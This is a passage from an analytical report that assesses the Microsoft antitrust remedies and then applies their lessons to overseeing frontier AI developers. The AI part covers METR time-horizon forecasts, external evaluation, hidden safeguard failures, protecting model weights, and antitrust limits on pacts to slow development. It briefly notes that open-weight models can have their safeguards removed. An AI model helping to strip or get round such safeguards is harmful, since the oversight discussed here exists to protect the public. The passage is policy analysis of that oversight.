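Genakos and colleagues identified a case where the argument fails. Some customers, such as large offices, care a great deal about servers and are not very sensitive to the price of PCs. Microsoft would like to charge these customers more. It can do so by keeping the price of Windows on PCs moderate and charging a high price for its server software, but only if these customers have no good alternative. Microsoft can remove that alternative by making rival servers work worse.

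The tactic also loses Microsoft some PC sales, because some customers will buy fewer PCs if the servers they prefer stop working well. In an invented example, it wins Microsoft 1,000 server sales at a profit of $300 each and loses it 4,000 PC sales at a profit of $50 each, so Microsoft gains $300,000 and loses $200,000. The tactic is profitable here because Microsoft earns six times as much on a server sale as on a PC sale but loses only four PC sales for every server sale it gains.

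The economists estimated these quantities from quarterly American sales of PCs and servers between 1996 and 2001, and allowed for rivals changing their prices in response. They found that Microsoft had an incentive to degrade the connection, especially around 2000. They also quote a 1997 email in which Gates wrote of using Microsoft's control of servers "to do new protocols and lock out Sun and Oracle specifically".

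An incentive does not prove that Microsoft acted on it, and the study states that its method cannot establish how much of Microsoft's rise came from degraded connections. Two of its authors had consulted for Sun, whose complaint started the European case. Still, the study weakens the objection that the protocol duty addressed a problem that did not exist. It cannot show whether the duty worked, because its data end in 2001, before any company had a licence.

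### The Justice Department's claims of success

The Department of Justice twice declared the judgments a success. Its *Justice Department Tells Court That Microsoft Settlement Promotes Competition and Consumer Choice* (2007) listed several developments: Firefox, Opera and Apple's Safari were competing with Internet Explorer, people were using Apple's iTunes and Adobe's Flash for music and video, web services were replacing email programs on the PC, and Dell and Lenovo were offering PCs with Linux instead of Windows. When the judgment expired in May 2011, the department went further, saying that nearly every market for desktop middleware had become more competitive and that the judgment had helped create the conditions for cloud computing and mobile devices to threaten Windows.

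In its 2011 statement, the Justice Department was assessing its own settlement, and it described what happened after the judgment without showing that the judgment caused it. The Seattle technology news site GeekWire called the statement "a fascinating exercise in the principles of cause and effect".

It is fairer to ask which clause could have helped each product on the list. The connection is clearest for the Linux PCs. Microsoft had charged IBM more for Windows while IBM was promoting a rival operating system, and the 2002 judgments forbade that kind of retaliation. Dell could sell Linux machines without fearing for its Windows licence, but few people bought them.

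Firefox has a weaker connection to the judgments. They protected a manufacturer's right to install a rival browser, but most Firefox users downloaded it themselves. The appeals court had said in 2001 that downloading was a much less efficient way to reach users than pre-installation, but by 2004 broadband had made downloading easier.

iTunes is harder to classify. Picker regards the iPod, which Apple released in October 2001, as a product that antitrust seemingly did not influence. But most iPod buyers owned Windows PCs, and Apple needed iTunes to run well on them after it released a Windows version in 2003. A Microsoft that felt free to hamper rival media software might have made this harder. It is a reasonable guess that the judgments gave Apple some security, but no one has produced evidence that Apple relied on it.

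The boldest of these claims, about cloud computing and mobile devices, has the least support. The judgments' definition of a personal computer excluded phones and servers, so the judgments could have helped cloud and mobile products only indirectly, by stopping Microsoft from using Windows against them.

### What would it mean to restore competition?

Critics and defenders of the 2002 judgments agree on many of the facts. They disagree mainly about what the judgments were for.

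Carl Shapiro, an economist at Berkeley, titled his 2009 article on the judgment "Microsoft: A Remedial Failure". In a passage quoted in the Colorado Attorney General's *Lessons from Microsoft* (2025), he accepts that the judgment stopped the illegal conduct, as intended, but argues that it failed because it had "done nothing significant to affirmatively restore competition". A company that breaks the law to protect a monopoly keeps that monopoly if a court only orders it to stop.

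Hawker and Lande made the same complaint in *As Antitrust Case Ends, Microsoft Is Victorious In Defeat* (2011), when the judgments expired. The appeals court had said a remedy should end the illegal monopoly and deny the company the fruits of its violation. Windows still had more than 80% of the market, and buyers had no more choice of operating system than in 2001. Hawker and Lande concluded that orders about conduct are unlikely to work, because a company with good lawyers can evade them.

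The Justice Department answered that no court had found that Microsoft acquired its monopoly illegally, only that it had protected the monopoly illegally. The judgments were therefore supposed to revive the threat from middleware and let the market decide the outcome. Katz and Rogerson (2009), in *The Applications Barrier to Entry and Its Implications for the Microsoft Remedies*, show that even this aim can mean two things. It might mean protecting any new threat that appeared while the judgments lasted, or making sure that Microsoft again faced a threat as strong as Netscape had been.

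The judgments did well by the weaker standard but badly by the stronger one. When Katz and Rogerson wrote, Windows had more than 90% of PCs, Internet Explorer had about 80% of browser use and Firefox had about 15%. Netscape had once been the leading browser. They also explained why companies still depended on Windows despite the growth of web services. In 2007, an analyst at the research firm Gartner estimated that 70% to 80% of a typical large company's applications still required Windows. Companies keep old programs for ten or fifteen years, and developers have little reason to rewrite them for the web while nearly every customer has Windows.

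Katz and Rogerson said they would change their minds if most users had installed another company's middleware and most developers wrote for it, including developers of older programs. They would also change their minds if software ran Windows programs reliably on rival systems, or if new devices could replace the PC. They mentioned televisions and game consoles as possible replacements, but called them "more of a hope for the future" than a current threat. They didn't mention phones, although the iPhone was already on sale. Two capable economists looking for the next threat to Windows missed the most important one, which is a reason to be cautious about blaming the people who drafted the orders in 2002 for not foreseeing it.

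Microsoft's side argued that the web had already done what the judgments were meant to do. David Heiner, a Microsoft lawyer, replied to Shapiro in "Microsoft: A Remedial Success?" (2012). Lopatka and Page cite the article for the point that Microsoft had come to largely support industry standards, as the European remedy required. Evans, Nichols and Schmalensee had defended the American remedies earlier, in *U.S. v. Microsoft* (2005). According to the abstract on Open Library, they thought the remedies "struck a reasonable balance" between preventing illegal acts and leaving Microsoft free to compete. All three had consulted for Microsoft, and Schmalensee had been its main economic witness at trial.

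Shapiro was not disinterested either. In 2000 he gave the government a declaration supporting the breakup. He expected the breakup to lower the barriers to entry into operating systems. For example, a separate applications company would have had good reason to sell Microsoft Office for Linux, and users could then have left Windows without giving up Word.

The case against the judgments is only as strong as the case for the breakup. Lopatka and Page think the breakup would have made things worse by replacing one monopoly with two, one in operating systems and one in office software. Each would have added its own mark-up without considering how this would reduce the other's sales, so prices would probably have risen. Supervision would also have continued, since somebody would have had to police dealings between the two companies for years. Nobody can test either prediction. Shapiro's incentive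 argument about Office seems strong to me only if Linux was otherwise ready for ordinary users, which it was not in 2000.

The judgments were also limited because the evidence of causation at trial was thin. Nobody had established how much competition Microsoft destroyed, so there was no way to say how much the judgments should restore.

Robert Litan, Roger Noll and William Nordhaus had predicted the disappointment in a 2002 comment on the settlement, which Brookings (2016) later put online. They expected loopholes and a "defective enforcement mechanism", and concluded that the settlement would not restore competition. That conclusion has held up better than their view of enforcement, which was too pessimistic because the Technical Committee proved much more useful than its critics had thought it would be.

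Andrew Gavil and Harry First take a position between the two camps in *The Microsoft Antitrust Cases* (2014). They think existing antitrust law coped with a new industry but that effective remedies were hard to obtain. Their view fits the evidence well. The courts identified what Microsoft had done wrong and stopped most of it, but by then the competitor it had harmed was gone.

### Did a watched Microsoft leave room for Google and Firefox?

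Some people credit the case with a larger effect that status reports could not measure. Tim Wu argued in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018) that Microsoft left a generation of internet companies alone because it feared another lawsuit. In the early 2000s, more than 90% of people browsing the web used Internet Explorer. Microsoft could have made the browser send searches to Microsoft's own service or display warnings on Google's pages, but it did neither.

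The most convincing evidence for this claim would be a document showing that a manager proposed obstructing Google and a lawyer refused because of the judgments. The closest public evidence comes from Gene Burrus, a former Microsoft lawyer, who told the New York Times Magazine in 2018 that the company had held back because it did not want to get into trouble again. His account is plausible, but he gave it long afterwards, when he was working for companies with complaints against Google.

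The evidence is better for smaller effects, such as the search settings in Internet Explorer 7 and the changes to desktop search in Vista. Google was already the leading search engine when these decisions were made in 2006 and 2007, so they may have protected its position but cannot explain how it gained it. Google had contracts to supply search results to Yahoo and AOL before the judgments took effect, and Microsoft did not launch its own search engine until 2005. The main reason Microsoft did not obstruct Google before then was probably that it had not seen how much money there was in search.

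Microsoft's neglect of Internet Explorer also explains much of Firefox's success. Microsoft released Internet Explorer 6 in August 2001 and no new version until October 2006. Version 6 became notorious for security flaws, and Firefox was safer and had better features. Mozilla gave Firefox away and earned its money from search, mostly from Google, so Microsoft could not ruin it by giving Internet Explorer away, as it had done to Netscape. The litigation even helped Internet Explorer in one respect. Microsoft's 2003 settlement with AOL gave AOL free use of the browser for seven years, and two months later AOL dismissed most of Netscape's remaining programmers.

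A comparison between places where different rules applied is more informative than any of these stories. Hawker and Lande credited the European choice screen with successfully challenging Internet Explorer. They were writing in May 2011, when, unknown to the Commission, many new PCs had stopped showing it. Picker compares Europe with the United States, which had no choice screen:

| | January 2009 | January 2018 | Share lost |
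|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 73% | 4.5% | About 94% |
| Europe | Just over 50% | 3.1% | About 94% |

Microsoft's browsers lost the same proportion of their users on both sides of the Atlantic. The choice screen may have sped up the decline while it was running, since Mozilla noticed a drop in downloads when it disappeared. Figures nine years apart would not show that effect. But the decline needs an explanation that applies to both places. Google's Chrome, which was released in 2008 and advertised on Google's search page, is an obvious one. Lopatka and Page note that Chrome overtook Internet Explorer worldwide in 2012, the year after the American judgments expired. Phones are another obvious explanation, because they came with browsers from Apple or Google.

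Phones also offer a rough test of the claim about a watched Microsoft. The 2002 judgments did not cover phone software, so Microsoft was as free as any other company to favour its own browser and search engine there, but it still lost. This suggests that a competitor with a better product could beat Microsoft without a court's help, at least where Microsoft did not already have a monopoly.

The test is imperfect because phones were not wholly separate from PCs. Until October 2011, an iPhone owner needed a computer running iTunes to set up the phone, and for most people that computer ran Windows. Microsoft could have made iTunes unreliable, but the judgments and the memory of the trial gave it good reasons not to. This is probably the most plausible way oversight helped a mobile rival, though again there is no direct evidence that Microsoft considered interfering with iTunes.

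Lopatka and Page report that in late 2022 Windows still ran just under 80% of desktop computers. When phones and tablets are included, it ran only about 30% of devices, while Google's Android ran about 40%. Twenty years after the judgments began, Microsoft had kept most of its original monopoly, but the monopoly mattered much less, mostly because of the web and phones. The judgments most likely contributed by making Microsoft hesitate to use Windows against either of them, but too little evidence survives to say how often it hesitated.

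## Where the comparison with frontier AI fails

The parties to the American case expected usable protocol documentation from Microsoft by February 2003, but the plaintiffs did not accept it until April 2011. That eight-year delay is about twice as long as ChatGPT has existed. If an AI developer's documents took as long, they would describe models that nobody used any more.

### How far AI could move during one extension

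METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. It gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long skilled people need for the same work. It then fits a curve that shows how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The "time horizon" in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the task length at which this curve predicts a given success rate, usually 50%.

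*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The last extension of the American judgments lasted 18 months. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double five times in that period, growing from 27 hours to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. A judge who wrote an order with three-day tasks in mind would be supervising models capable of five-month tasks by the time the order expired.

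The result depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. A January note for METR (2026) by one of the method's main authors gives a long-run doubling time of six to seven months, which would make the factor only six to eight. Even a 10% error in the 3.6-month figure would change the factor to 23 or 47. The same calculation for Microsoft's whole delay gives 27 doublings and a factor of more than 130 million, which is not credible.

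The time horizons are also uncertain. METR's estimate for one model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that multiplying the horizon by the same factor is not always equally difficult. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

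A time horizon 32 times as long also does not make a model 32 times as dangerous, or even 32 times as useful. METR's tasks were mostly self-contained, whereas a person on a five-month project works with colleagues and changes plans. Succeeding half the time is not enough for work that must be reliable. Models also do worse where success is hard to check. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

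Even forecasts a few months ahead have been wrong in both directions. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she thought this was much too low because a new model had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to her original guess, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

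The best way to deal with the problem of speed is to tie duties to models instead of dates. Part of the 2002 judgment did this by requiring Microsoft to disclose its middleware's interfaces by the last major test release of each new version. Under a similar rule, a developer that released six models in a year would go through six rounds of checks. But developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so the duty should begin with internal use. The tests also have to keep up with the models, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

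Microsoft's eight years of oversight also lasted longer than necessary, because the company understaffed the work at first and its overseers took years to discover how poor the documents were.

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, reject the claim that AI moves too fast to regulate, because the structure of the industry is fairly stable even though its models change quickly. They also cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators know too little about a technology when it is new, and by the time they understand it, the industry is powerful enough to stop them. But courts may be cautious about forward-looking orders because, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini observes, judges have become more aware of how suddenly technology can displace a dominant company.

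### Failures that nobody complains about

Microsoft's rivals usually knew when the company had shut them out, and they had lawyers and a motive to complain. A hidden safety failure may have no such victim to report it. If a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons stop working, the failure harms no one until someone exploits it.

The contrast is less sharp for Microsoft's technical duties. The Department of Justice's April 2011 report listed 837 outstanding documentation issues. The Technical Committee had found 561 of them, Microsoft's staff 246 and licensees only 30. The committee had filed many issues at once the previous December, which inflated its share, but even Microsoft's staff had found about eight times as many as the licensees, the companies the documents were meant to help.

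AI oversight can use similar sources of information. Employees can report a danger, developers can file incident reports, and outside evaluators can test the models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each would independently catch 40% of dangerous failures. Together they would miss about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

That figure assumes that somebody inside the company knows about the failure. If nobody does, neither the employees nor the company can report it. Only the evaluators could catch it, and in this example they would miss 60% of such failures. Whistleblower laws and reporting duties therefore help mainly against concealment and do little about ignorance, which was the greater problem with Microsoft's documentation and will probably be common at AI developers too.

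### Harm that no order can undo

A market can at least partly recover from an illegal monopoly. Netscape never regained its position, but within a few years users again had a serious alternative to Internet Explorer. But nobody can recall a pathogen that has spread, or model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The Commerce Department was able to take two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026 because customers used them over the internet and had no copies.

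Penalties after the event also deter less when the possible harm exceeds the company's value. For example, a developer worth $500 billion might release a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so society should be willing to spend up to that amount to remove the risk. But the developer cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. A purely selfish developer would therefore spend at most a tenth of what society should, even if it were certain to be held liable for any disaster.

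This is a good reason to check some models before anyone uses them. But a false alarm can delay a model that would have helped doctors or scientists, and nobody will notice the patients who would have benefited. The strictest checks should therefore be for harms that cannot be reversed. A model that gives bad tax advice can be corrected later, and its users compensated.

Antitrust remedies have a milder version of the same problem. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that consolidation can reshape a market in ways that later enforcement cannot effectively undo. The Microsoft case supports this warning, since Netscape had already lost the browser market by the time the appeals court ruled.

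### Source code and model weights

Outsiders who read Windows source code could have leaked trade secrets or found flaws for hackers to use. Jim Allchin, the Microsoft executive who ran Windows, testified in 2002 that disclosing some of its technical details could endanger national security. Yet the next year Microsoft began letting foreign governments, including those of Russia and China, inspect the source code. By April 2011, six licensees of Microsoft's protocols also had access to it at no extra charge.

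A frontier developer that keeps its weights secret could not treat them as casually as Microsoft treated its source code. A rival that obtained some Windows source code would still have needed years of work before it could sell a competing system, whereas a government that stole a model's weights could use the model as soon as it had enough computers. A confidentiality agreement might have let Microsoft recover its losses from a careless expert, but financial compensation would not let an AI developer retrieve stolen weights.

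Having evaluators work on the developer's own computers protects the weights, but the evaluators can still learn things that would help a rival, such as how a model was trained. Publishing the evidence is therefore harder than getting access to it. When Anthropic removed evidence from the November assessment, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still had to trust METR's judgment of the missing evidence, but they knew which parts they were taking on trust.

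A government could go further by giving some evaluators security clearances and letting them report in full to officials. Officials might then classify embarrassing findings along with dangerous ones. Microsoft's overseers had to explain themselves in public court filings, but outsiders would need some other way to check on AI evaluators who work under secrecy rules.

### One monopolist or many developers

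The American court supervised one company, which it had found to be a monopolist. Several companies train frontier models, some of them outside the United States, and no court has found that any of them has a monopoly in AI models. A regulator that gave each company its own technical committee would have to staff several teams from a small pool of experts.

Competition also makes delay riskier for AI developers than it was for Microsoft. A PC manufacturer unhappy about a late version of Windows had no other supplier to turn to, so Microsoft could wait for a legal review without losing customers. An AI developer that holds back a model for two months may lose customers to a rival that has not. It will therefore resist checks more strongly, and a rule that binds only some developers will favour the others.

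A statute solves part of this problem because it can bind every large developer at once, including foreign ones. The European Commission could fine Microsoft, an American company, because it sold its products in Europe, and the AI Act reaches foreign developers in a similar way. Supervising several firms also lets a regulator compare them. If four developers report that a safety test takes two weeks, a fifth will struggle to explain why it needs six months.

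Open-weight models are harder to oversee because their developers publish the weights, so anyone can run a copy, alter it or remove its safeguards. A regulator can demand tests before publication if the developer is within its reach. If the developer is in a country that will not cooperate, the regulator can act only against companies that host or use the model. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest acting at bottlenecks that many AI users share, for instance by requiring cloud companies to screen their customers. That would cover large operations that rent computers, but probably not someone who runs a small model at home.

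### When concentration is the danger

Some people think the main risk of AI is that so few companies control it. For them, the Microsoft case is a direct precedent and doesn't need to be restated in terms of safety. The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman give the fullest version of this view. They divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. There are many applications, but they depend on a few suppliers. When Narechania and Sitaraman wrote, Nvidia had 80% to 95% of the market for the graphics chips used in AI, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing.

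Several of the dangers they describe would also worry a safety regulator. If most hospitals relied on one model for diagnoses, a flaw in its training could cause the same mistake everywhere. An attack on one cloud provider could shut down dozens of services. A few very rich companies could also use their political influence to weaken the rules that apply to them.

They fear conduct familiar from the Windows cases. A company that controls the layer other products are built on can favour its own applications, copy its customers' products or make it hard to switch to a rival. One of their remedies, requiring rival systems to work together, has the same purpose as Microsoft's duty to license its protocols.

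But they would rather have rules in place beforehand than rely on another case like Microsoft's. Such rules could ban owning certain layers together, require companies to treat customers equally, or provide computing publicly. Antitrust enforcement begins after the harm, takes years and deals with one company at a time, and American courts have made several kinds of claim harder to win. Page and Childers, who disliked the protocol duty, also thought that duties to share belong in regulation, so people who disagree about whether the courts were too hard on Microsoft can still agree that courts are the wrong place to run a technology industry.

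The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, argues that the analogy with Microsoft is weak. ITIF's *Antitrust and AI* summarizes its testimony to a House subcommittee in 2025. ITIF testified that the PC industry had depended on Windows and Intel, while a range of firms competed at every layer of the AI industry. It said that new companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic led in models, and that China was trying to overtake the United States. It also argued that Microsoft had tried to suppress the next wave of technology, whereas today's large companies were investing enormous sums in it. ITIF concluded that heavy antitrust enforcement was premature.

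ITIF is right that no company controls AI models as Microsoft controlled PC operating systems. A lawyer trying to repeat the 1998 case would have trouble with the first step, proving monopoly power in a defined market. Berin, Suzor and Cerione note in *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* that courts have yet to decide whether chips, cloud services and models are separate markets or one. They also report Judge Mehta's finding that generative AI companies can compete with Google better than any traditional search developer has in decades.

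The argument from investment is weaker. Microsoft put $150 million into Apple in 1997 as part of the arrangement that made Internet Explorer the Mac's default browser, so a company can fund a partner and still harm a rival. In October 2025 a group of ChatGPT users sued Microsoft over its investment in OpenAI. According to Berin and colleagues, the users blamed an exclusive cloud deal for restricting OpenAI's computing power and raising subscription prices. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future* (2026) asks whether the frontier companies will become independent competitors or stay dependent on today's technology giants. ITIF's account fits the first outcome much better. It also fits the market for models better than the market for chips, where one company's share was as large as Microsoft's had been.

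More competition would not necessarily make AI safer. It would reduce the damage from a single flawed model and leave customers with alternatives, but it would also give each developer a stronger reason to release models early.

### May developers agree to slow down?

Developers could relieve that pressure by promising each other to wait, but antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from making such promises. Microsoft's main offence was monopolization, under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, whereas promises between competitors come under Section 1, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade". According to an analysis in Lawfare, courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, and judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

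Good intentions are not enough under either test. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that a defendant could not justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers who agreed to delay their models would have to avoid a very similar argument.

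The legal risk depends on how far an agreement limits each company's own decisions. These ratings are rough, since no court has ruled on such agreements between AI developers:

| Agreement | Effect on competition | Likely risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about ways of defeating safeguards | Each company still decides what to sell and when | Low |
| Use the same tests for dangerous abilities | Large companies might choose tests that small ones cannot afford | Low to moderate |
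| Examine each other's unreleased models | Each learns its rivals' plans | Moderate |
| Stop training or releasing models above a set level | Customers wait longer for better models | High |

On the last kind of agreement, a second Lawfare analysis quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Those details make cheating harder, but they also make the pause look more like a pact between competitors about when to sell their products.

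In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development that could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said his company would not wait for one. Public statements in favour of caution do not prove that the companies agreed to anything, but the lawsuit gives their lawyers a reason to advise against making them.

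Just Security reports that employees of leading AI developers often name their in-house lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason for the lack of cooperation between developers. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 (Arnold & Porter, 2026).

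Cooperation has continued on a narrower problem. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect "adversarial distillation", which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The companies were unsure how much they could lawfully share. Stopping such copying may keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but it also protects the three companies from cheaper competitors, and an antitrust official would want to know which purpose was the main one.

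Specialists disagree about how serious the obstacle is. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection, such as asking the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement. ProMarket, by contrast, warns that even a well-meant alliance of large companies to share security information risks violating Section 1. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), several contributors debated whether existing law can recognize genuine safety cooperation or whether such cooperation needs special protection.

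Developers have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* reported in September 2026 that senators had tried to add one to the annual defence bill. The administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks without an exemption.

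Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down could also let the leading companies spend less on research while keeping their prices up. But a developer may sincerely want a law and also want permission to act with its rivals until Congress passes one. A narrow exemption could cover the sharing of safety information, require a government official to attend the meetings, and exclude prices, customers and release dates.

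It would not cover a pause, the agreement developers most need permission for. Legislators could instead set the threshold themselves and bar every developer from releasing a model above it until the model passed specified tests. Each company would then wait because the law required it to, so a court would have no private agreement to condemn.
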